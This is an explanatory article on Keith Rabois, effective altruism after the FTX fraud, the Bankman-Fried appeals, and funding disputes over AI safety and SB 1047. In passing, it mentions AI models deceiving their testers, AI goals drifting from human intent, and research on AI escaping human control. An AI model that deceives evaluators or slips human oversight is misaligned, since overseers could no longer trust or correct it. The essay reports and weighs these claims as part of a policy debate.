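# Keith Rabois on effective altruism after the FTX collapse

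## Who Keith Rabois is, and how FTX was tied to effective altruism

Keith Rabois is an American technology executive and venture capitalist, and a managing director of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. He has a reputation as a public critic of effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to benefit others most, and acts on the result. That reputation is tied to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the movement's most famous donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Some of the money he had promised was for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, so the scandal became part of an argument about AI.

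### Rabois's career

Rabois practised law for several years before he joined PayPal, the online payments company, in November 2000. For two years he ran its business development, public affairs and policy. PayPal's early staff went on to found or finance so many other companies that the press calls them the "PayPal Mafia". Other members include Peter Thiel, whom Rabois had known since Stanford, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn. Rabois worked at LinkedIn from 2005 to 2007 and became chief operating officer of Square, another payments company, in 2010.

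He left Square in January 2013 and joined Khosla Ventures that March. The next year he co-founded Opendoor, which buys and sells homes. In 2019 he moved to Founders Fund, Thiel's firm, as a general partner, and he was still there when FTX failed. He returned to Khosla Ventures in January 2024 as one of five managing directors.

Rabois's return to Khosla Ventures matters for interpreting his views on AI. Khosla was the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since 2024, he has helped to run a firm that gains if OpenAI grows and could lose if safety rules slow it down, and people in EA-funded organisations have often argued for such rules. This financial interest does not make his arguments wrong, and it cannot explain what he thought in November 2022, when he worked for a different firm.

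FTX also embarrassed Rabois's own profession, venture capital. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms, had invested in the exchange and published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried, which it took down when the company ran out of cash. Bankman-Fried had also invested $200 million with Sequoia. Both the charities and the professional investors, who had every reason to look at the accounts, missed the fraud.

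### From malaria nets to AI safety

Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s around a few Oxford philosophers, chiefly William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and American charity evaluators such as GiveWell. They started by observing that some charities achieve many times more per dollar than others and that donors seldom check. Insecticide-treated bed nets became the movement's symbol because they are cheap and randomised trials had measured how many child deaths they prevent. GiveWell estimates that saving a life this way costs several thousand dollars.

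Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. The argument is that a graduate who takes a job at an aid charity mostly displaces the next applicant, who would have done it nearly as well. If the graduate instead goes into finance and gives away half a large salary, the donations can pay for several new posts, and the person who would otherwise have had the finance job would probably have given away very little.

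Effective altruists use the same arithmetic to get from bed nets to AI. They often compare options by expected value, the average result of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. If a research project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today in expectation. Saving that many lives with bed nets, at $5,000 each, would cost $40 million. Including the people who would live in later centuries if humanity survived makes the number of lives enormously larger. People usually arrive at longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, through this reasoning. Longtermists looked for events that could end or permanently damage civilisation, and focused mainly on engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the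 AI case to a wide audience. Large donors then began to support this work, above all Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give most of their money through Coefficient Giving, a funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

The one-in-a-million figure is the weak point. The estimate for nets is based on trials, but the figure for an AI project is someone's judgement, and changing it by a factor of a hundred reverses the comparison. Effective altruists have argued about this among themselves for years, and many still give to global health.

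### Bankman-Fried, Alameda and FTX

Bankman-Fried came to finance through effective altruism. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and while he was a student MacAskill made the case to him in person for earning to give. Bankman-Fried interned at Jane Street, a trading firm, in the summer of 2013 and joined full-time after graduating in 2014. He also joined Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and gave away about half of his salary. In the autumn of 2017 he left Jane Street and worked for some weeks as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations.

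That November he and a colleague from the Centre, Tara Mac Aulay, founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Its early capital came from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and funds AI safety work, and from the investor Luke Ding. The usual story of Alameda's rise is that Bankman-Fried noticed bitcoin selling for more in Japan than in the United States and moved up to $25 million a day to profit from the difference.

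A less flattering account from a former employee appears in the discussion on the EA Forum, the movement's message board, below a statement that Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues posted when FTX failed. By this account, the Japanese trade made between $10 million and $30 million, but the firm lost almost all of it through bad trades and mismanaged assets before a large group of staff walked out in 2018. Senior managers had offered to buy Bankman-Fried out, but he refused and bought them out instead. He was in a strong position because he alone legally owned the company.

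Another person who left thought people were making the episode sound too sinister, and stressed Bankman-Fried's enormous appetite for risk, which anyone could hear on a podcast. The first employee disagreed, saying the trouble was "a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards". Both were writing from memory some four years later, and the harsher of the two admitted to having had one of the lowest opinions of Bankman-Fried in the firm. Still, the accounts agree that a serious break happened before FTX existed. How much the movement's leaders knew about it affects who shares the blame for what came later.

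Bankman-Fried founded FTX in April 2019. He ran it from Hong Kong, then from the Bahamas starting in September 2021, and at his peak he was the 41st-richest person in America. He still described his career as earning to give. In 2022 he and his colleagues funded the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making programme that backed longtermist projects, including AI safety, and had MacAskill on its team. By September of that year it had committed around $160 million to 110 nonprofits. Bankman-Fried separately invested $500 million in Anthropic, then a young AI company.

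### Where the customers' money went

An exchange is supposed to keep its customers' deposits available for them. FTX let Alameda have them, and the trial brought out how.

Traders on FTX could borrow from one another if they put up collateral. Senior engineers testified that, at Bankman-Fried's direction, they had given Alameda a practically unlimited credit line and exempted it from posting collateral. FTX would have automatically closed the positions of any other customer who lost heavily on borrowed money, but Alameda could keep trading and draw on other people's deposits.

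Alameda got the larger sum in a simpler way. Before FTX had a bank account, customers who wanted to deposit dollars sent them to Alameda, which was supposed to hold the money for the exchange or pass it on, but spent it instead. The resulting debt, about $8 billion, did not appear on Alameda's main account at FTX, so Alameda would have looked much healthier to anyone who checked there. Bankman-Fried testified that he had assumed the money was in a bank or had reached FTX, and that he confirmed the truth only in October or November 2022. Other executives acknowledged that he might not have known exactly how the system processed the deposits, but said that he alone was in charge of both companies.

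### November 2022

FTX collapsed in about ten days. The news site CoinDesk reported that most of Alameda's holdings were FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. That made the two companies dependent on each other. If confidence in FTX fell, the token would lose value, and so would the assets Alameda would need to repay its debts. Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance and held a large amount of FTT, then announced that Binance would sell the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them.

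On November 8 Zhao said that Binance had tentatively agreed to buy FTX, and the token lost 80 percent of its value the same day. Binance backed out on November 9, citing reports of mishandled customer funds. On November 11 FTX, Alameda and more than 130 related entities filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive. The sentencing judge later put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

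The Future Fund's five team members, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, resigned that week. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for the fund. They condemned any deception FTX's leaders may have engaged in. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to, which left grantees who had planned around the money without it.

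Within days, Bankman-Fried made matters worse for the movement by agreeing, in an exchange with Vox writer Kelsey Piper, that his talk of ethics had been "mostly a front". He later said he had meant things like corporate social responsibility, not effective altruism, malaria nets or pandemic prevention.

### The criminal case and the appeals

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on December 12, 2022, and he was soon extradited to New York. His trial opened in October 2023. Three of his closest colleagues testified against him under plea deals: Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The defence argued that he was an overworked, inexperienced founder who had made mistakes but had not meant to defraud anyone. On November 2, 2023, the jury found him guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. On March 28, 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan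 sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried has since tried several ways to overturn the verdict and sentence, but neither has changed. On appeal, he mainly argued that Kaplan had wrongly kept the jury from hearing that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually get their money back. There is some truth to those claims about the investments and repayment. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the crypto industry, points out that the Anthropic stake became very valuable after the collapse and substantially helped to repay customers. But the bankruptcy estate based repayments on the dollar value of accounts in November 2022, so customers missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

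The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, rejected the argument on June 12, 2026. It reasoned that getting money by a material lie is fraud, whether or not the liar intends the victim to end up poorer. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". Under this rule, neither good odds of repaying the money nor a good cause is a defence. The court also found the evidence against him robust and upheld the forfeiture order.

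Bankman-Fried separately sought a new trial. According to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*, he told the judge in April 2026 that he had written the motion himself and now wanted to withdraw it because he did not expect a fair hearing. The judge denied him a new trial.

Bankman-Fried's application for a pardon from President Trump became public in the same week as the appeal ruling. Hoffman (2026), in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn 'Captain Ahab' Judge*, noted that Bankman-Fried had, oddly, chosen a category of clemency that takes effect only after a prisoner has served the sentence. But a president can ignore the category and grant something broader.

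In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind, and whether the $11 billion order is an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. On the first question, the lawyer Jeffrey Fisher told CNN, in remarks that Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) reproduces, that if losses are legally irrelevant, prosecutors should not have been able to suggest to the jury that people lost money while the defendant could not answer. By early December 2026 there was no report of a ruling on the petition or of a pardon, and Bankman-Fried was still in federal prison.

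## What Rabois has said about effective altruism and AI safety

Rabois has a reputation as a critic of effective altruism, but no known quotation supports it. No dated post or interview has been found in which he discusses the movement, Bankman-Fried or the FTX Future Fund, either before or after November 2022. Without remarks from before and after the collapse, nobody can show that it made him more hostile to the movement. He may well have written something, since he posts constantly on X, where old posts are easy to delete and hard to search.

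In an October 2025 post, Rabois questioned whether Anthropic means what it says about safety. Anthropic is not an EA organisation, but people often treat it as an offshoot of the movement because Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were among its early investors. The post does not mention EA and is not about the philosophy or its adherents.

### The OpenAI board crisis and other people's words

In November 2023 several well-known investors attacked effective altruism or the people worried about AI, and their words are easy to misattribute to Rabois. On November 17 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement for the dismissal. Altman returned within days.

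Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, wrote of the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and argued that misapplying it could have set back the benefits of AI. This criticizes the philosophy, or at least how the directors used it, but the view is Khosla's, and Rabois was not working for him at the time.

The transcript of *Vinod Khosla and Keith Rabois on Building and Investing in Enduring Companies* (2026), an interview with both men on the podcast Uncapped with Jack Altman, attributes to Rabois the claim that he was the first to offer Jack's brother, Sam Altman, money for whatever Sam did next. The speaker was almost certainly Khosla, who had the stake in OpenAI. The transcript also swaps the two men's names elsewhere.

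Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, also posted heavily that weekend. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, described him as furious at the "doomer" movement. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity, and many such people have no connection to EA. Two years later, David Sacks, like Rabois a PayPal veteran, picked a well-publicised fight over AI safety, and Rabois did join that one.

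### "Shut down the company"

By October 2025 Sacks was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had just published an essay about his fears. He wrote that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and that they behave strangely when those goals do not quite match what people want. He also saw a path to systems that begin to design their successors.

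Sacks replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit one company and burden its competitors. He held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

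A policy disagreement lay behind this. According to CNBC's *As Anthropic tries to keep pace with OpenAI*, Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. It had then endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring AI companies to disclose how they handle safety. Anthropic argued that without such a rule, competition would increasingly encourage companies to cut back their own safety programmes. Sacks cared most about speed because he saw the United States as in a race with China.

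Rabois, whose husband works in the Trump administration, posted that same week that if Anthropic really believed its rhetoric about safety, it could always "shut down the company" and then lobby.

The short post's argument is that people who thought their product might cause a catastrophe would stop making it. By this reasoning, Anthropic cannot believe what it says, because it has not stopped, and its lobbying must have some other purpose. Sacks had already said what he thought that purpose was.

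The first step is doubtful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to build safer AI, and the usual defence of the company is that others will build powerful systems whatever it does, so closing would leave the field to less careful developers. Someone can believe this sincerely even if it is wrong. The post is also only about Anthropic's honesty, and AI might still be dangerous if the company turned out to be cynical.

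Some of the people most worried about AI would agree with Rabois's demand. Some writers on the EA Forum argue that a leading AI company should shut down, that plenty of safety research can use existing models, and that the fear of being sued by investors is a terrible excuse for carrying on. But they believe the danger is real, whereas Rabois was using the demand to suggest that Anthropic does not believe it.

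No EA-aligned writer seems to have answered Rabois directly, which is unsurprising because his remarks were only two sentences in a dispute between others. Anthropic gave CNBC no comment. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported a defence of the company the following week that was aimed at Sacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected Sacks's claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's call for beneficial AI. Reid Hoffman, Rabois's former PayPal colleague, also sided with the company.

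### How he talked about AI in 2026

In the January interview on Uncapped with Jack Altman, Rabois said he had invested in no AI companies before he rejoined Khosla Ventures, but that they had made up about 70 percent of his investments since. He thought that if he had not rejoined the firm, he would have either missed the whole AI wave or been reckless.

He gave another long interview in April 2026, *Hard truths about building in the AI era* (Rachitsky, 2026), in which AI catastrophe never came up. He expected AI to "radically reorient lots of people's careers", maybe including his own. He said it made no sense for a startup to plan its product a year ahead, because tasks that had been impossible in November were fairly easy by March. He dwelt on a commercial threat, that the big AI companies might become so capable that they leave startups no room.

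Rabois came close to giving a general view about worrying when he looked back on his years as a lawyer. He said law school had trained him to spot everything that can go wrong. He called this "moderately useful" but poor preparation for an entrepreneur, because anyone can list the ways a company might fail and the art is in solving them. He was talking about startups, where the worst outcome is usually that the company closes and its backers lose their money, so the remark doesn't establish his view of AI safety.

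Rabois's rule for investing is closer to the reasoning of effective altruists than his reputation suggests. He told Rachitsky that he backs a founder at an early stage if there is a non-zero chance that this person will change an industry or the world. He accepts that even excellent early-stage investors fail more often than they succeed. This is expected-value reasoning, in which a few enormous successes pay for many failures. But an investor can lose only what he put in and usually learns within some years whether he was right, while a donor trying to prevent extinction may never know. Rabois could therefore consistently accept this reasoning for startups and reject it for AI risk.

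When asked in the Uncapped with Jack Altman interview what a founder could not do without, Rabois and Khosla both answered "Ethics" and said the way to judge it was mostly through references. In April, Rabois recalled an investor at the venture firm Greylock who taught that you should keep calling a founder's references until you reach a negative one. Bankman-Fried's name did not come up, but the rule fits his case, because the people who left Alameda in 2018 could have given a negative reference to Sequoia or to the leaders of effective altruism.

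## Does FTX discredit effective altruism and the AI safety work it funds?

The arguments that FTX discredits effective altruism come from people other than Rabois. Some critics say the movement's ideas led Bankman-Fried to steal. Others say its leaders vouched for him even though they had heard enough about him to keep their distance. Opponents of AI regulation mostly argue instead that AI safety work is suspect because EA donors fund it.

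### Did the ideas lead to the fraud?

To blame the ideas, a critic has to show that effective altruists taught donors to maximise expected value without fear of risk, that Bankman-Fried believed them, and that someone who believes this will gamble with other people's deposits when the odds look good.

The claim about what they taught is largely fair. A private person has good reason to avoid huge gambles, because a second fortune adds little to a comfortable life and losing the first is a disaster. But a donor's second billion can buy almost as many bed nets as the first. In a 2022 interview with Bankman-Fried, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. After the collapse, 80,000 Hours said in an added note that it no longer endorsed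 the interview's presentation of Bankman-Fried as a positive example.

This reasoning works only if the worst possible result is zero. FTX's failure left customers, staff and grantees much worse off than if the company had never existed, and a proper expected-value calculation must include that harm as a large negative value.

The best evidence of what Bankman-Fried believed is his January interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Cowen described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised caveats about whether the two Earths would interact, then accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical.

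Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. Ten rounds multiply it by 1.02¹⁰, about 1.22, so a player who maximizes expected value should keep playing. But anything survives only if the player wins all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12 percent, or one in 840. The whole average comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. As the rounds continue, the expected value grows without limit while the chance of having anything left shrinks towards zero.

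Cowen objected that the game would end in "nonexistence", and Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence". Professional gamblers have a standard way to avoid such ruin, the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth rate of a bankroll. For an even-money bet with a 51 percent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2 percent of the bankroll.

Judge Kaplan was referring to this attitude at the sentencing when he described Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life". Cowen (2024) set this remark beside the interview in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Gleb Tsipursky had already argued in Fortune (2022) that this way of making decisions brought down FTX. Bankman-Fried's "mostly a front" message is evidence against his sincerity, but he had been giving away half his salary years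 before he attracted public attention.

The weakest step is from the bet to the theft. The game resembles what happened at FTX in that the player risks billions of lives without asking anyone. But it involves no lying, and everyone knows the odds, whereas FTX told customers that their deposits were safe. To go from taking the bet to stealing, Bankman-Fried also had to think that deceiving people is acceptable when the expected value is positive. He told Cowen that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by the total happiness they produce, and that view has no separate rule against theft. Even so, it is hard to see how the calculation could favour stealing after counting the customers' savings and the damage to every cause he supported.

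MacAskill replied that effective altruism does have a rule against "ends justify the means" reasoning. He pointed to passages in his own and Toby Ord's books, which came out before the collapse. Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* quotes him as writing that anyone at FTX who committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". Wiblin likewise said that it is wrong under any plausible ethics for a trader to cover losses by betting other people's money. Moskovitz, who funds the movement, was more critical of it. He wrote that EA had either encouraged the behaviour or "provided a convenient rationalization", and that both were bad.

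*Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, a post on the EA Forum, compares blaming effective altruists with blaming the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik if Bankman-Fried had happened to admire one of her heroines. I

 think the comparison fails, because Novik never talked him into a career or joined the team that gave away his money, and MacAskill did both.

Moskovitz's second possibility seems about right. Effective altruism's ideas plausibly strengthened Bankman-Fried's existing appetite for risk and gave him a flattering way to describe it. They do not explain his dishonesty, since Bernard Madoff and Enron's executives ran enormous frauds without being influenced by moral philosophy.

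### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

The case against the movement's leaders rests mainly on TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, which adds much to the story of the 2018 walkout at Alameda. That April, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried after writing a document in which they accused him of "gross negligence" and misreporting numbers. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. When he refused to step down, all four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

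Around the same time, Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. TIME's sources said at least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. A person who had raised the matter with him wrote, in emails the magazine reviewed, that he had dismissed it as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported part of the story within a week of the bankruptcy.

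Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but the leaders kept working with him. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, gave roughly $33 million that year to organisations connected with MacAskill. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation then under way.

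Nobody who raised concerns about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019 claims to have reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on the scale of FTX's. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former Alameda employee who left in the walkout, disputes parts of TIME's account. One of TIME's sources had described Bankman-Fried threatening to destroy people who crossed him. The employee wrote that Bankman-Fried had let them tell job candidates not to join, and had paid them for equity that the two had agreed on only informally. The employee still thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, and conceded that Alameda's poor bookkeeping should perhaps have led to a better prediction about FTX's.

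Defenders of the leaders also argue that a few philosophers had no chance of spotting a fraud missed by people whose job is to read accounts. Venture firms and other investors put about $2 billion into FTX, and Carpenter (2022), in *Tech venture capital fueled FTX’s rise*, describes how little they asked for in return. FTX gave them messy, incomplete spreadsheets instead of audited accounts, and they took no seats on its board, which consisted of Bankman-Fried, a former FTX executive and a lawyer in Antigua.

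Some effective altruists reject the excuse that professional investors also missed the problems at FTX. Kaufman (2022) argued in *If Professional Investors Missed This* that the movement had much more at stake than Sequoia did. A venture firm expects many of its investments to fail and can lose only the money it put in. FTX accounted for a large share of the movement's expected funding, and the movement had also lent FTX its reputation, which can become a liability. Ben Kuhn added in the comments that effective altruists had years to look into Bankman-Fried and access to people who had left Alameda, while investors often have to decide quickly.

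Geoffrey Miller replied that Kaufman was putting too much guilt on people whom a donor had betrayed. He said that venture capitalists, crypto experts, political fundraisers and journalists had all been fooled, and he compared the movement to scientists who rely on a colleague's published data and later learn that he made it up. Miller admitted that the comparison is weaker if the leaders had known the colleague personally for years, as they had in this case. I think Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, made the better defence. He pointed out that professional traders also missed the problem, despite having a strong incentive to find it, because they kept their own capital on FTX and could have gone out of business if it failed.

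People could decline to deal with Bankman-Fried without detecting the fraud. Andreessen Horowitz passed on FTX partly because its partners did not trust him, according to a Semafor report that Carpenter cites. Fortune (2022) reported that Our World in Data, a research publisher, applied for a Future Fund grant but turned it down after its trustees did their own checks. Effective altruism's leaders probably could not have known about the misuse of customer deposits, but they had plenty of reason not to vouch for him to Musk.

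This matters for AI safety, where so much rests on personal judgement. Anyone who gave to AI projects mainly because MacAskill or Beckstead recommended them has a reason to re-examine the case for those projects.

### Does EA money taint AI safety?

Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, made this argument very briefly in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill to require companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model to test it for dangers such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Tan responded to a list of EA-affiliated groups supporting the bill by writing "EA just doing EA things". Spelled out, the argument is that EA donors fund the bill's supporters, that the money explains their support, and that lawmakers can therefore disregard that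 support.

Jacob Davis reports in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. He says nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", with the overwhelming share of that going to AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

FTX's money is now a small part of the funding that has gone to effective altruism and AI safety. The Future Fund's $160 million, for all causes, was a third of what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risks in 2025 alone. Bankman-Fried put more money into AI through his Anthropic stake, which was an investment, not a grant. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at around $1.5 trillion, so the buyers' returns far exceeded those of FTX's customers.

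It is harder to show that the money explains the bill's support. *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* reproduces a press release in which the sponsors listed more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of leading AI companies, several unions and the National Organization for Women among the bill's backers. Sponsors choose such lists to impress, but nobody supposes that Tallinn funds the Iron Workers union. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, joked in *SB 1047* that one progressive group behind it "isn't part of our conspiracy" and had joined because it wanted a public computing cluster. He was most excited about an endorsement from Musk. Anthropic, which critics treat as practically an EA organisation, had stepped back from supporting the bill, and Amodei said that such regulation was premature.

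Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. Its opponents had better arguments than Tan's. Critics, including the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, said the bill was vague and could make developers liable for what others did with their models. Whether those objections are sound does not depend on what effective altruists have funded.

In November 2025, David Sacks made the broader claim that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited polls in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 percent in the United States. The gap is real, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of one foundation's grants, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including who controls the press. By September 2026, the movement's name could be used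 as a criticism without further argument. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department posted a picture of President Trump captioned "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Funding mainly influences which questions people study. A donor who worries about extinction will pay for research on it, and most applicants will already be worried about it too. After some years there are many papers on how AI might escape human control and fewer on subjects that no rich donor cares about. A reader who judges the danger by the number of worried experts will overestimate it.

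If researchers report that a model deceived its testers, a sceptic can rerun the experiment, and the result will not depend on who paid for the first one. But nobody can rerun a researcher's estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, so it makes sense to ask how that researcher was chosen and who pays the salary. The same goes for personal testimony. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of catastrophe, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, replied that Coxon had been a committed "doomer" with EA connections before he took the job. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming inside the company, though his earlier views have no bearing on whether the company's systems are dangerous.

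The same test applies to investors. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 and takes Open Philanthropy money, said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", which is Tan's argument directed at investors. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), in a letter to the bill's author, predicted that it would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. The firm makes money from AI startups, but its prediction could still be correct. Khosla at least disclosed his firm's stake in OpenAI when he attacked the directors' effective altruism in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The test also applies to Rabois, since most of his recent investments are in AI. But he did not make Tan's argument, because his post about Anthropic did not mention its donors.

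Donors and investors are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects billions of dollars from the IPO to reach EA causes. Torres, a former sympathiser who now calls the movement a cult, thinks this should worry people. It might, because AI safety groups that depend on Anthropic fortunes would find it awkward to call for rules that reduce the company's value. This conflict of interest is more current than any involving FTX.

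### The movement's record and its newer critics

In November 2023, a year after FTX failed, Alexander defended effective altruism by listing its achievements, including his estimate that its global health work had saved about 200,000 lives. This is a strong reply to the claim that FTX shows the movement does more harm than good, since it is hard to argue that even an $8 billion theft outweighs saving that many lives. It is a much weaker defense of AI safety work, because nobody can count the lives that work has saved. Several of his readers replied that they admired the malaria work but dismissed the worries about AI.

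Some critics would not give the movement full credit for the malaria work either. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, points out that the development economists Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomised trials of aid programmes before effective altruism existed. Early effective altruists did rely heavily on their findings, but moving large sums to the programmes that did well in trials is also an achievement. Scharpf's main complaint is that the philosophy lets very rich people in technology feel good about how they make their money. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) makes the same complaint in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, and Bankman-Fried is an obvious example for both.

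Davis's article in Jacobin barely relies on FTX. He accepts that bed nets are a good use of money but complains that effective altruists now spend most of their money on conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people like themselves. The movement's own standards say a cause should be neglected and tractable, and he argues that AI safety is neither, because investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe.

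The point about neglect is weak. People buy Anthropic shares because they expect profits from AI, and the share price does not measure how much anyone spends on preventing disasters. Davis is more persuasive when he says that safety research often makes AI more capable. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. This method made chatbots much more useful. Many effective altruists share his worry about such work.

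Malaria grants also go to malaria specialists, so paying insiders is not damning in itself. But the results of an AI safety fellowship are much harder to check, and the people best able to judge whether it was worth the money often depend on the same few donors.
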